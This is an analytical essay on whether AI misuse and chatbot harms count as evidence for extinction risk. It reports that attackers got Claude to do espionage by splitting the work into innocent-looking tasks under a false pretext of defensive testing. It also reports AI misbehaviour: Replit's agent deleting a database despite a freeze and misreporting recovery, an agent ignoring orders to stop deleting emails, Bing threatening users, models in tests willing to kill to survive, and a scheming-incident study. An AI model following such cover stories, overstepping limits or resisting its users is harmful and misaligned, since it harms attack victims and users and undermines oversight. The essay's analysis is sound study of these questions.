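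The recording mentioned personal data, disinformation and inequality, but it demonstrated that software could imitate a senator well enough to fool people listening at home. Senator Richard Blumenthal recalled it at a later hearing, and his office published the transcript as *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. He said the future "is not science fiction or fantasy" but "here and now". This was true of voice cloning, but whether it was true of anything else depends on which future his listeners had in mind.

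Jennifer DeStefano, a mother from Scottsdale, Arizona, had a far worse experience with the technology. On January 20, 2023, she answered a call from an unknown number and heard what she took to be her teenage daughter pleading for her life. According to Courthouse News, the callers told DeStefano to get into a van with a bag over her head and $50,000 in cash, and threatened to kill her and her daughter if she brought less. Then her husband told her their daughter was safe with him.

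DeStefano testified at a hearing on June 13 alongside a computer scientist and two policy specialists, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2023). Gizmodo's *Mom Recounts ‘Terrorizing’ Deepfake Kidnapping Scam in Gripping Testimony* quotes her as saying, "There is no limit to the depth of evil AI can enable." DeStefano's word "enable" means that people do the evil, though out of context the sentence could pass for a warning about extinction. Courthouse News reports that some lawmakers wanted to avoid repeating their slow response to social media. Her story gave them a good reason to act quickly, whatever they thought about superintelligence.

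Later that year a Philadelphia lawyer told senators about a similar scam, in which the caller used his son's voice. *Testimony before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging* (Schildhorn, 2023) dates the call to February 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT came out. Criminals evidently did not need the general-purpose systems that worry advocates most, so a rise in such frauds would be weak evidence of how those systems behave.

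### ControlAI's campaign against deepfakes

ControlAI now campaigns only about extinction, but from December 2023 to June 2024 it tried to get deepfakes banned. Its *Campaign against Deepfakes* lists the results: 64 supporters in the UK's legislatures, a motion in the Scottish Parliament, draft bills for Britain and the United States, and a global coalition. ControlAI's *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (January 2024) put the growth in deepfake sexual content at over 400% in a year and in deepfake fraud at 3,000%.

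Existing British law mostly dealt with people who shared fake sexual images. ControlAI wanted liability to cover production too, and its *Campaign Statement* extends liability to those who make the technology. The "supply chain" in the slogan means the people and companies involved, from the developer of a model to the person who posts the fake.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at UC Berkeley, organised an open letter with the same slogan in February 2024, and Yoshua Bengio signed it (Insurance Journal, 2024). The letter, *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024), begins with experts' warnings that AI "could cause significant harm to humanity" and adds that the ability to imitate real people makes its impact much greater. Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Stakeholders Call to Outlaw Deepfakes* (2024) summarises the letter's demands as a ban on deepfake child pornography,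 criminal penalties for people who create or spread harmful deepfakes, and a duty on developers to prevent such misuse. A reader could support all of these demands without accepting the warning about humanity.

Many of the campaign's allies were not concerned with extinction risk. ControlAI counts it as an achievement that its coalition came "chiefly" from "outside the AI risk sphere". *Artist Rights Alliance, Annie Lennox Speak Out with Ban Deepfakes Campaign* (Cumming, 2024) reports that the singer Annie Lennox joined the wider Ban Deepfakes campaign in August 2024. It also names the psychologist Steven Pinker, a well-known sceptic about AI doom, as a supporter.

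### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming agent. On November 13, it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which described an operation against roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got into a few of them. Anthropic was highly confident that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group, and believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention".

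Human operators still chose the targets and built the software that ran Claude. Because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, the operators split the attack into small tasks that looked innocent and told Claude it worked for a security firm doing defensive tests. Claude then explored the networks, wrote code to exploit the flaws it found, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence.

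Anthropic's full report puts the human share at 10 to 20% of the total effort. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. People also authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take.

The word "autonomous" is therefore ambiguous, since it can mean either working with little help or choosing what work to do. Claude needed little help to carry out the work, but it did not choose the work. The much-quoted figure of 80 to 90% automation measures only how little help Claude needed.

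Claude also made mistakes. It claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic initially overstated Claude's speed, saying that it had made thousands of requests per second at its peak. A day after publication, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

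On the day the news came out, Democratic senator Chris Murphy told his followers to "wake the f up". "This is going to destroy us," he wrote, unless AI regulation became a national priority "tomorrow", Common Dreams reported. He did not say whether "this" meant automated spying or AI in general.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets rules written to its own advantage. LeCun added that they were scaring everyone with "dubious studies" so that open-source models would be "regulated out of existence". IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* presents this as a denial that a Chinese group was responsible. LeCun's own words do not mention China, but he reposted someone else's analysis that questioned the attribution.

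Security professionals also had doubts about the report. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who complained that Anthropic gave defenders no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have targeted them. He called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Dan Tentler, who founded a security company, refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. The analysis that LeCun reposted was weaker. Its author had asked Claude whether the report contained any evidence of Chinese state involvement, and Claude answered that it did not. The lack of published evidence was a reasonable complaint, but it could not show who the attackers were.

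The suggestion that Anthropic had fooled Murphy is hard to believe. Perrigo (2025) reports in *TIME100 AI 2025* that in June 2025 Murphy had accused the leading AI companies of a "fraud" on the American people and dismissed "any talk about ethical or moral AI" as "whitewash". The report probably gave him another reason for something he already wanted.

Anthropic also did not use its announcement to ask for laws or limits on open models. It recommended sharing threat information, improving detection and trying out AI for defence. Anthropic sells AI, so the announcement is better evidence of a sales pitch than of a plot against its open-source competitors.

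LeCun's worry about open models is still reasonable. Anthropic responded to the attack partly by banning accounts, but nobody can ban someone from using a model on their own computer. A law that required developers to detect and stop misuse would therefore burden open models much more than Claude. Transformer's *Silicon Valley should put the mask back on* reported a prediction that open models would soon be able to run such operations too, which would make legislators more eager for such a law. Meta had released open models of its own, so LeCun's employer also had an interest in whether such a law passed. However, The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* noted that he was reportedly about to leave.

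### More cases, and better evidence

On September 10, 2026, Anthropic published a much longer collection of cases, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, surveillance, fraud, weapons development and biological research. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they can't be used to estimate how common misuse is.

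According to Anthropic, every class of attacker it investigated had adopted the methods it described in November 2025. A French-speaking activist used stolen access keys in a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. AI agents did nearly all the work when an affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters collected login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. A group that appeared to be spying for Russia had agents check whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, rewrite it until they couldn't.

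The doubts raised in November 2025 about whether AI could do such work now look outdated. Most of the evidence still comes from Anthropic, but this time the company published technical indicators for many cases. Microsoft had separately described the hotel Wi-Fi attack that the Russian group used. But people still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents stole.

One fraud case shows how easily a listener could mistake misuse for misalignment. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake profiles on dating apps, which talked to at least 25,000 real people in two weeks of April 2026. An advocate could truthfully say that an AI had deceived 25,000 people, and many listeners would picture an AI scheming on its own. But the studio had ordered the deception and instructed Claude never to admit to being automated. More troublingly, in a few sampled conversations Claude recognised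 the harm in its reasoning and carried on in character, including with users who had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress.

Anthropic also reported several failures of its safeguards. Claude refused to write one report for a Chinese surveillance operation, but after more prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for the authorities to "control". Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user, but refused less consistently when the user split the work into smaller pieces.

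### What misuse can and cannot show

Misuse is good evidence of capability. The espionage cases show that AI agents can break into real organisations with little help, an ability that any catastrophe involving hacking would require. The cause of these incidents will presumably persist, because there will always be spies and thieves.

It is also good evidence of weak safeguards. The operators in 2025 got past Claude's training with a cover story. If a developer cannot make today's model reliably refuse harmful requests, there is little reason to trust it to control a much more capable one. This is the closest connection between misuse and the fear of losing control. But a model that falls for a cover story, like a person who falls for a con, is showing poor judgement rather than carrying out a secret plan.

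Misuse can also show that regulation is slow. Common Dreams quotes the California state senator Scott Wiener, who responded to the espionage report by noting that a law requiring large AI companies to disclose their safety practices had taken two years to pass. He added that the industry, apart from Anthropic, was still pushing for a federal ban on state AI rules.

None of this is evidence that an AI system has aims of its own. If anything, Claude was too obedient in the espionage campaign. Spies would use a good hacking agent whether or not AI training tends to produce systems with their own aims, so the fact that they used one barely changes the probability that it does.

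### Conflating causes, scales and agendas

Critics often use "conflation" for three different faults, and an advocate may commit one without the others.

Conflation of cause means presenting misuse as misalignment. Glyn Moody objected on these grounds to calling agents "rogue", and The Stack made a similar complaint when it said that Murphy had previously misunderstood AI hype. The charge is fair against anyone who says that Claude attacked 30 organisations without mentioning that spies were using it.

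Advocates can reply that in both problems the developer has failed to make a model behave as intended. That is a good reply if their point is about safeguards, but it does not help them show that AI systems develop their own goals.

The cause is even easier to mistake when people give up control deliberately. Anthropic's 2026 collection includes a case in which a group of freelancers in Russia designed a swarm of attack drones. A small AI model on board could choose targets, including people, and trigger the explosion without human approval. The freelancers tested the software in simulation and on real circuit boards. A drone that killed this way would be doing what its designers wanted, even though it sounds like a machine out of control.

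Conflation of scale means presenting a fraud as a step towards extinction. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) describes the extinction warnings of 2025 as a chain from an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, to superintelligence and then to lethal misalignment. A fake kidnapping call is not evidence for any of those steps. More such calls would mean more stolen money and more terrified parents, but they would not bring extinction closer, because fraudsters need living victims.

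The best reply is that misuse could cause a catastrophe without any of that chain. Transformer cites the journalist Shakeel Hashim's point that many serious AI risks do not depend on AI that matches people in every area. Someone who wanted to kill many people might use AI to do it, even if the system had no aims of its own.

Anthropic's biological cases are the most relevant to this reply. In one, a researcher outside the United States used older Claude models in work on bird flu that included plans to adapt the virus to mammals. Anthropic judged the help mostly clerical and denied that its cases showed an imminent biological threat from Claude. An advocate can fairly cite these cases as a reason to worry about pandemics. Voice-cloning fraud can't replace them as evidence, because it involves different skills, different safeguards and criminals with different motives.

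Conflation of agenda means using present harms to win support for a different policy. LeCun has made a version of this charge for years. In October 2023 he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to achieve regulatory capture, as reported in Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023). In 2026 he still argued that the fears were overblown, in a speech at the United Nations that Belshaw (2026) transcribed with approval in *On the importance of Open Source AI*.

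On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, also accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). This was a month before the espionage report, so he cannot have been responding to it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the accusation, and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

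Nonprofits don't sell models, but they may still have a reason to lead with harms that are not their main concern. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, and that people worry more when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. A campaigner who mainly fears extinction could take this as advice to talk about those subjects instead. Someone who joined ControlAI's coalition because of fake sexual images might reasonably have wondered in 2025 whether they had helped build a campaign about a different concern.

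Advocates can answer that one remedy may address several risks. The Ban Deepfakes coalition wanted liability at every stage of the supply chain, including for AI companies. A general duty on developers to prevent foreseeable harm from their models would cover both voice cloners and hacking agents. People who want that duty for different reasons can honestly campaign for it together, as in most political coalitions.

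This answer works only if the policy would help with the harm the advocate cites. ControlAI's deepfake campaign meets that condition because it used deepfakes to argue for a law against them. An advertisement that used DeStefano's story to demand a halt to superintelligence would not meet it, because the halt would not have prevented the phone call she received.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

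Other critics think advocates pay too little attention to present harms. In 2023 LeCun said that hypothetical dangers were diverting attention from real ones, such as the exploitation of workers and data theft. The same year an editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* discusses the editorial and also quotes a *Washington Post* article in which critics thought such claims sounded "closer to a religion than research". The complaint that advocates neglect present harms is hard to make against those who often mention fraud victims.

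Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines and short introductions about existential risks, another read five about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

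Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. The extinction headlines had a modest effect on fears of extinction. They raised the rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate risks should have fallen:

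| Rating of immediate risks | Experiment | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
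| Impact (1 to 10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they were testing dozens of hypotheses, some of which would look true by chance.

Six of the seven estimates are positive, so concern about present harms rose slightly if it changed at all. The exception, a fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate risks in May, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not reappear in the larger June experiment. In June, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of both about equally.

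In a University of Zurich statement, Gilardi concluded that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomed the result but objected to Hoes announcing it with the phrase "sci-fi doom". The phrase suggests that she was not trying to help the advocates.

The experiments measured what individuals thought just after reading a few headlines, so they cannot show what happens to legislators' time, newspaper space or research money. Those resources are limited in a way that concern may not be. For example, a Senate committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence has less time for fraud.

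In their article, Hoes and Gilardi report the effects of extinction headlines. They do not report whether reading about present harms made anyone more afraid of extinction, which matters more for advocates who cite frauds and cyberattacks. Participants' answers about existential and immediate risks formed two distinct clusters, so people do not simply treat AI danger as one thing.

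## Chatbot harms that no developer intended

Chatbots also cause harm that nobody intended, unlike the harm from AI-assisted fraud and spying. Some advocates cite these cases as evidence that developers cannot control what they build. If they are right, these cases are more relevant to superintelligence than any case of fraud.

### Nate Soares on the death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI that August. About two weeks later, Nate Soares, whose book with Yudkowsky was about to come out, told the *Guardian* that people should see the case as a warning about superintelligent AI (Milmo, *Warning over mental health impact of AI chatbots*, 2025).

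Soares argued that OpenAI had not intended ChatGPT to behave as it did with Adam. In his view, AI companies try to train their systems to be helpful and avoid harm, but the systems end up pursuing something slightly different. He argued that this gap matters more as the systems become smarter, because a superintelligence with slightly wrong aims would do things nobody had asked for and have far more power to do them. He saw Adam's death as an early form of this problem, and proposed a global ban on progress towards superintelligence.

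Soares's argument works only if the harm came from a limit on what developers can do, one that would remain even if they tried harder. It is not enough to show that OpenAI never wanted the outcome, since carmakers don't want crashes either.

### The lawsuit and OpenAI's answer

The Raines' lawyers gave a nearly opposite account, calling the death "not a glitch or unforeseen edge case" but "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" (ABC7 Chicago, *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide*). According to Fortune (2025), they allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious Adam's conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement and session length ahead of safety. The Raines later amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had also relaxed its rules for such conversations in the year before Adam died.

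Matthew Raine told senators that ChatGPT began as a homework helper and became his son Adam's closest companion. In *Written Testimony* (Raine, 2025), he says it told Adam that it knew him better than his brother did and discouraged him from letting his family discover his plans. By the family's count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did.

OpenAI responded in November 2025 that a full reading of the chats showed the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". The company said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it of suicidal thoughts going back several years, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It also blamed his "misuse" of the product and said its terms forbid seeking advice about self-harm, TechSpot reported. OpenAI will have trouble arguing that it could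 not foresee such conversations, because it had built software to flag them.

The two counts are compatible. A message that urges someone to call a crisis line may mention suicide, so the 1,275 mentions probably include some of the referrals. And a hundred referrals spread over months would not cancel the effect of other messages that encouraged him. Raine acknowledges in *Questions for the Record* (2025), his written answers to senators, that warnings appeared at times, but he says they never stopped the conversation and eventually disappeared.

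It is harder to establish what would have happened without ChatGPT. In September 2025 Sam Altman estimated that 1,500 people a week might be talking to ChatGPT about suicide before killing themselves, and Raine repeated the figure to the Senate. Altman took roughly 15,000 suicides a week worldwide and assumed that about a tenth of those people used ChatGPT. His estimate would be the same whether ChatGPT caused suicides, prevented them or had no effect. With so many users, some deaths will follow long conversations by coincidence. The evidence in Adam's case is stronger than timing alone because it comes from the content of the messages.

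### Unintended, but for what reason?

If ChatGPT did contribute to Adam's death, there are at least three explanations that do not require any mysterious drive in the machine.

One explanation is that OpenAI tuned the product to please people. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025) argues that chatbots designed for engagement often validate whatever users think, which is risky for people in crisis. In a later case, Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, "skewed toward" overly supportive responses. The admission concerned an update released two weeks after Adam's death that lasted only a few days, so the update cannot explain his conversations. It does show how such behaviour arises, because OpenAI had added a reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up,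 which weakened other training that had limited flattery.

Soares could reasonably cite this episode as support, because OpenAI rewarded approval hoping for helpfulness and got flattery. But if a company rewards approval or long sessions because they are good for business, the problem is its incentives. A law or an expensive lawsuit could persuade it to reward something else, without anyone having to solve a deep scientific problem.

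Another explanation is that ChatGPT's safeguards weakened. Fortune reported that on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safety training could become less reliable over long conversations and promised to strengthen it. This explanation supports Soares's argument better, because the developer had tried to prevent the harm and its training failed. Even so, OpenAI could have ended the conversations or had a human review them without understanding why the training fails.

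The third explanation is negligence. Citing press reports, Raine told senators that OpenAI had cut months of safety testing for GPT-4o to one week to beat Google to market. If so, OpenAI had not done all it could, and the case is little evidence of the limits of what developers can do.

Looking at what happens when a company makes a serious effort can help separate these explanations. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 gave acceptable responses in 91% of a set of difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. The figures need some caution because OpenAI wrote the test and decided what was acceptable. They suggest that the company could have avoided much of the earlier failure but could not yet avoid all of it.

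OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model that the Raines blamed, from ChatGPT in February 2026. That April, Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, his father alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services after the boy expressed suicidal thoughts, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). If the allegation is right, the problem continued after GPT-4o was withdrawn, but it would still be unclear whether OpenAI could not fix it or had not done enough.

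Advocates can add that ChatGPT had the relevant knowledge. When asked how to respond to a suicidal teenager, it usually gives sensible advice. If it can describe the right behaviour and still not follow it, making it more knowledgeable will not solve the problem. This supports Soares's argument, although a model would show the same mismatch if the effects of its training faded over a long conversation.

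The inference from this case to superintelligence is much weaker. A chatbot that keeps agreeing with a despairing boy is dangerous to him, but nothing in the allegations suggests that it was seeking power or resisting correction. The case is some evidence that training is imprecise, but Soares needs separate arguments to show that imprecise training ends in mass death.

### Bing's threats in February 2023

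Microsoft had run into trouble with long conversations two years before Adam died. In February 2023 it added a chatbot, built on an OpenAI model, to its Bing search engine. Within days the chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, had told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife, and had threatened users who published its secret instructions. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that the model sometimes copied a user's tone. The company then limited each session to five questions.

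Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, collected examples of Bing Chat's behavior in a LessWrong post titled *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*. The claim that nobody intended the harm is easier to accept here than in the Raine case, because Microsoft had nothing to gain from a search engine that threatened its customers. But Hubinger was mainly surprised by how badly Microsoft and OpenAI seemed to have done the fine-tuning, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released less than three months earlier, had behaved better. Bing was therefore good evidence that a large company could release a system without knowing how it would act, but weaker evidence that nobody could have made it act properly.

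The crude limit on questions mostly worked, but it made the chatbot less useful, and Microsoft soon began to relax it. By 2025 the industry had known for two years that long conversations could go wrong. Soares could see this as a flaw that persists from one generation of models to the next, while the Raines' lawyers could see it as a known hazard that OpenAI had plenty of time to deal with. Both could be right, but the lawyers' interpretation does not require any theory about superintelligence.

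### Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025

On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares list the episode as evidence of "alien drives". xAI's rival OpenAI (2025) also cited the *Wall Street Journal*'s report of the posts in a court filing, in a trade-secrets case that xAI had brought against it.

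xAI apologised four days later and published its explanation. For about 16 hours, Grok had been running with instructions that told it not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to keep its replies engaging. When users wrote extremist posts, Grok matched them. xAI said that the underlying language model was not at fault, and it deleted the instructions.

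xAI had not asked for praise of Hitler, but it had asked for a chatbot that offended people and copied their tone. That makes it hard to say that nobody intended this, and "alien drives" is an odd description of a system that was largely following orders. The list would be more accurate if it mentioned the instructions.

The incident still supports a narrower claim. A few sentences that presumably looked harmless to whoever wrote them turned a product used by millions into a source of Nazi propaganda overnight. Developers cannot reliably predict the effects of a change in instructions by reading it, the way an engineer might predict the effect of a thicker beam. They have to run the system to find out. This is close to Soares's point about small differences between what people ask for and what they get, and it does not depend on the machine having wants.

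How much it supports him depends on how easily xAI could have caught the problem. Anyone who tested the new instructions on a sample of extremist posts would probably have noticed it within hours. xAI also had a warning in May, when an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions made it bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Two such failures in two months point to poor supervision inside one company. Once xAI found the cause, it was simple to remove, but a tendency that training has built into the model itself will not be.

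### What Adam's father asked for

Matthew Raine testified before a Senate subcommittee on September 16, 2025, the day Soares's book came out. *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025) lists four other witnesses: two parents, Megan Garcia and a mother who used the name Jane Doe, and two experts. Insurance Journal reported that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had begun an inquiry into chatbots and young users the week before the hearing.

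Raine said he was convinced that Adam's death was "avoidable" and blamed a company "more focused on speed and market share" than on young people's safety. He did not mention superintelligence. His one request was that OpenAI guarantee ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o. In later written answers, he asked Congress for transparency, mandatory safety testing and real penalties. In court, the family also sought damages, age checks, parental controls and a feature that would end some conversations.

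Raine also answered people who expect society to learn from AI's early mistakes. He told the senators that on the day Adam died, Altman had said in a public talk that companies should release AI systems and get feedback "while the stakes are relatively low". Raine asked, "low stakes for who?" Barnett and colleagues make a case similar to Altman's for releasing systems and fixing what goes wrong. This approach may make the technology safer in the long run, but the users who discover the faults, some of them children, have not agreed to it.

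Soares and Raine therefore disagree not only about policy but also about whether a more careful company could have prevented Adam's death with the means it had. If the death shows that developers cannot control their systems, OpenAI looks less careless, and Soares's remark that the company never intended the behaviour resembles an argument its defence lawyers might make. An advocate can still hold OpenAI responsible by arguing that it is reckless to sell a product that nobody knows how to control, but that is not the accusation the family made.

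The difference in remedies doesn't affect whether Soares's inference is sound, but it matters more when someone uses the family's story to ask for a law. Congress could grant everything the Raines requested without slowing the race to superintelligence. OpenAI eventually withdrew GPT-4o and went on building more powerful models. A ban on superintelligence would not have kept GPT-4o off the market or stopped the fake kidnapping call to DeStefano. An advocate who tells Adam's story to legislators should say what his parents asked for and that the advocate is asking for something else.

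Their demands overlap in places. Compulsory testing before release and less pressure to release quickly would serve both. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, told Fortune that the trial would examine whether OpenAI had rushed out a dangerous product "to try to win the AI race". Soares blames the same race, but his concern is its eventual outcome.

By December 2026, no court had decided who was responsible. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) joined the Raines' suit with 11 others in February, over the Raines' opposition, and paused them all until a trial judge took over. By December there were 33 coordinated suits, according to Focal News. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service, because the stricter rules of product liability apply only to products. In October, eight state attorneys general brought their own suits against OpenAI. Bernard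 and Hendrix note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that many of the accusations resemble those that states had made against Meta over social media.

The litigation could last for years, as Swift reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). If it reaches trial, it may produce better evidence on Soares's claim than his interview did. Lawyers in defective-design cases usually argue over whether a safer design was feasible, and OpenAI's internal records could show which fixes its engineers considered, what they expected those fixes to cost, and whether they tried any that failed.

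## Agent mishaps and the counting of incidents

An agent can do damage directly, whereas a chatbot can harm people only through what it tells them. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an American software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, even though he had ordered a code freeze, which meant it was not to change anything. It also told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating customers' live databases from the ones its agent works on.

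Lemkin posted the agent's replies on X, including one in which it said it had "panicked". That reply did much to make the story famous, but it is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a language model asked to explain itself will give a plausible explanation, and tends to give a remorseful one if the user is angry. The deletion itself is better evidence. Nobody had ordered it and an explicit instruction forbade it, which shows that an agent with access to important data may do what its user has ruled out. One case can't show how often this happens or whether it is becoming more common.

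### Three incidents in three weeks

David Krueger, a computer scientist on leave from the University of Montreal, runs Evitable, a nonprofit that wants to end the race to superintelligence. "One incident is a curiosity," Krueger (2026) writes in *Rogue AI is already here*, a commentary for *Fortune*. "Three in three weeks is a pattern." In one incident, an AI agent published an article attacking a software engineer who had rejected its code. In another, an agent used by Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, deleted her emails in bulk and ignored her orders to stop. In the third, a Chinese agent diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

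He adds two older examples, Bing's threats against the philosophy professor Seth Lazar in 2023 and Anthropic's tests in which models were willing to kill to survive. He argues that researchers do not understand the systems they train, that safety tests can reveal danger but never rule it out, and that competition pushes companies to release models anyway. He wants a global shutdown of advanced AI development, since stopping in one country would not stop the others. He thinks governments could achieve this by controlling or eliminating the advanced chips the work requires.

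The timing is slightly off. The attack on the engineer happened in mid-February and the deletion of Yue's emails in late February at the latest, but the commentary appeared on March 27. Krueger may have written it some weeks earlier. More importantly, the three events don't obviously share a cause. Yue said her agent lost her instruction when it condensed a long history to save memory. Krueger admits that "we have no idea why" the Chinese agent mined cryptocurrency. Only the attack on the engineer looks much like an agent pursuing an aim despite someone's resistance. Krueger also picked the three because they were alarming, and it isn't known how many other agent sessions went without incident.

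These incidents support his claim that agents already act against their users' wishes outside the laboratory. His case for controlling chips depends on the other claims, so Yue's loss of her emails makes it neither stronger nor weaker. The incidents more directly support a smaller complaint in the same article, that AI developers have no duty to report such events or let outsiders investigate them.

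### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

Advocates who want to show a trend can now cite a count of incidents. *Scheming in the wild*, by Tommy Shaffer Shane and two colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, looked for them in posts on X. The UK's AI Security Institute paid for the work, which became the Loss of Control Observatory.

The researchers first searched for posts that mentioned AI, contained either a word associated with scheming or an expression of alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. Their list of over 1,000 keywords included technical terms such as "gradient hacking" as well as "glitch", "holy crap" and "skynet". Between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026, the search returned 3,391,950 posts.

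A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything borderline, then screened these posts and kept 183,420. The paper's summary calls these "transcripts", but its glossary describes them as reports that "may or may not be credible".

Next, a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each remaining post with its images and scored it from 0 to 9. A post needed at least 5 to count. A score of 5 means that the post contains clear evidence of behaviour that looks misaligned or covert, and that an ordinary error is a less likely explanation, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is fairly minor or the post has some credibility problem. The model was instructed to choose the lower score when unsure and to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors. It scored 895 posts at 5 or higher.

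Finally, the researchers removed duplicates. Software grouped posts that described an event in similar words, then merged groups that involved the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. The researchers checked the larger groups separately. Of the 895 posts, 112 were about Yue's emails, and these became a single incident. The process left 698 incidents.

The monthly count rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and posts that combined AI with any negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. The researchers found no catastrophic case. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5 and none scored 9. The only incident to score 8 was the attack on Scott Shambaugh, the engineer who helps maintain a charting library that programmers download about 130 million times a month.

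### What "scheming-related" leaves out

Scheming requires both misalignment and concealment, but the 698 incidents are "scheming-related", a category that also includes behaviour with only one of the two. An agent that openly deletes the wrong folder can qualify, as can one that invents test results to hide that it never ran the test. Claude rated each post separately for misalignment and covertness, but the paper does not report how many of the 698 incidents involved both, so the number that were scheming in the strict sense is unknown.

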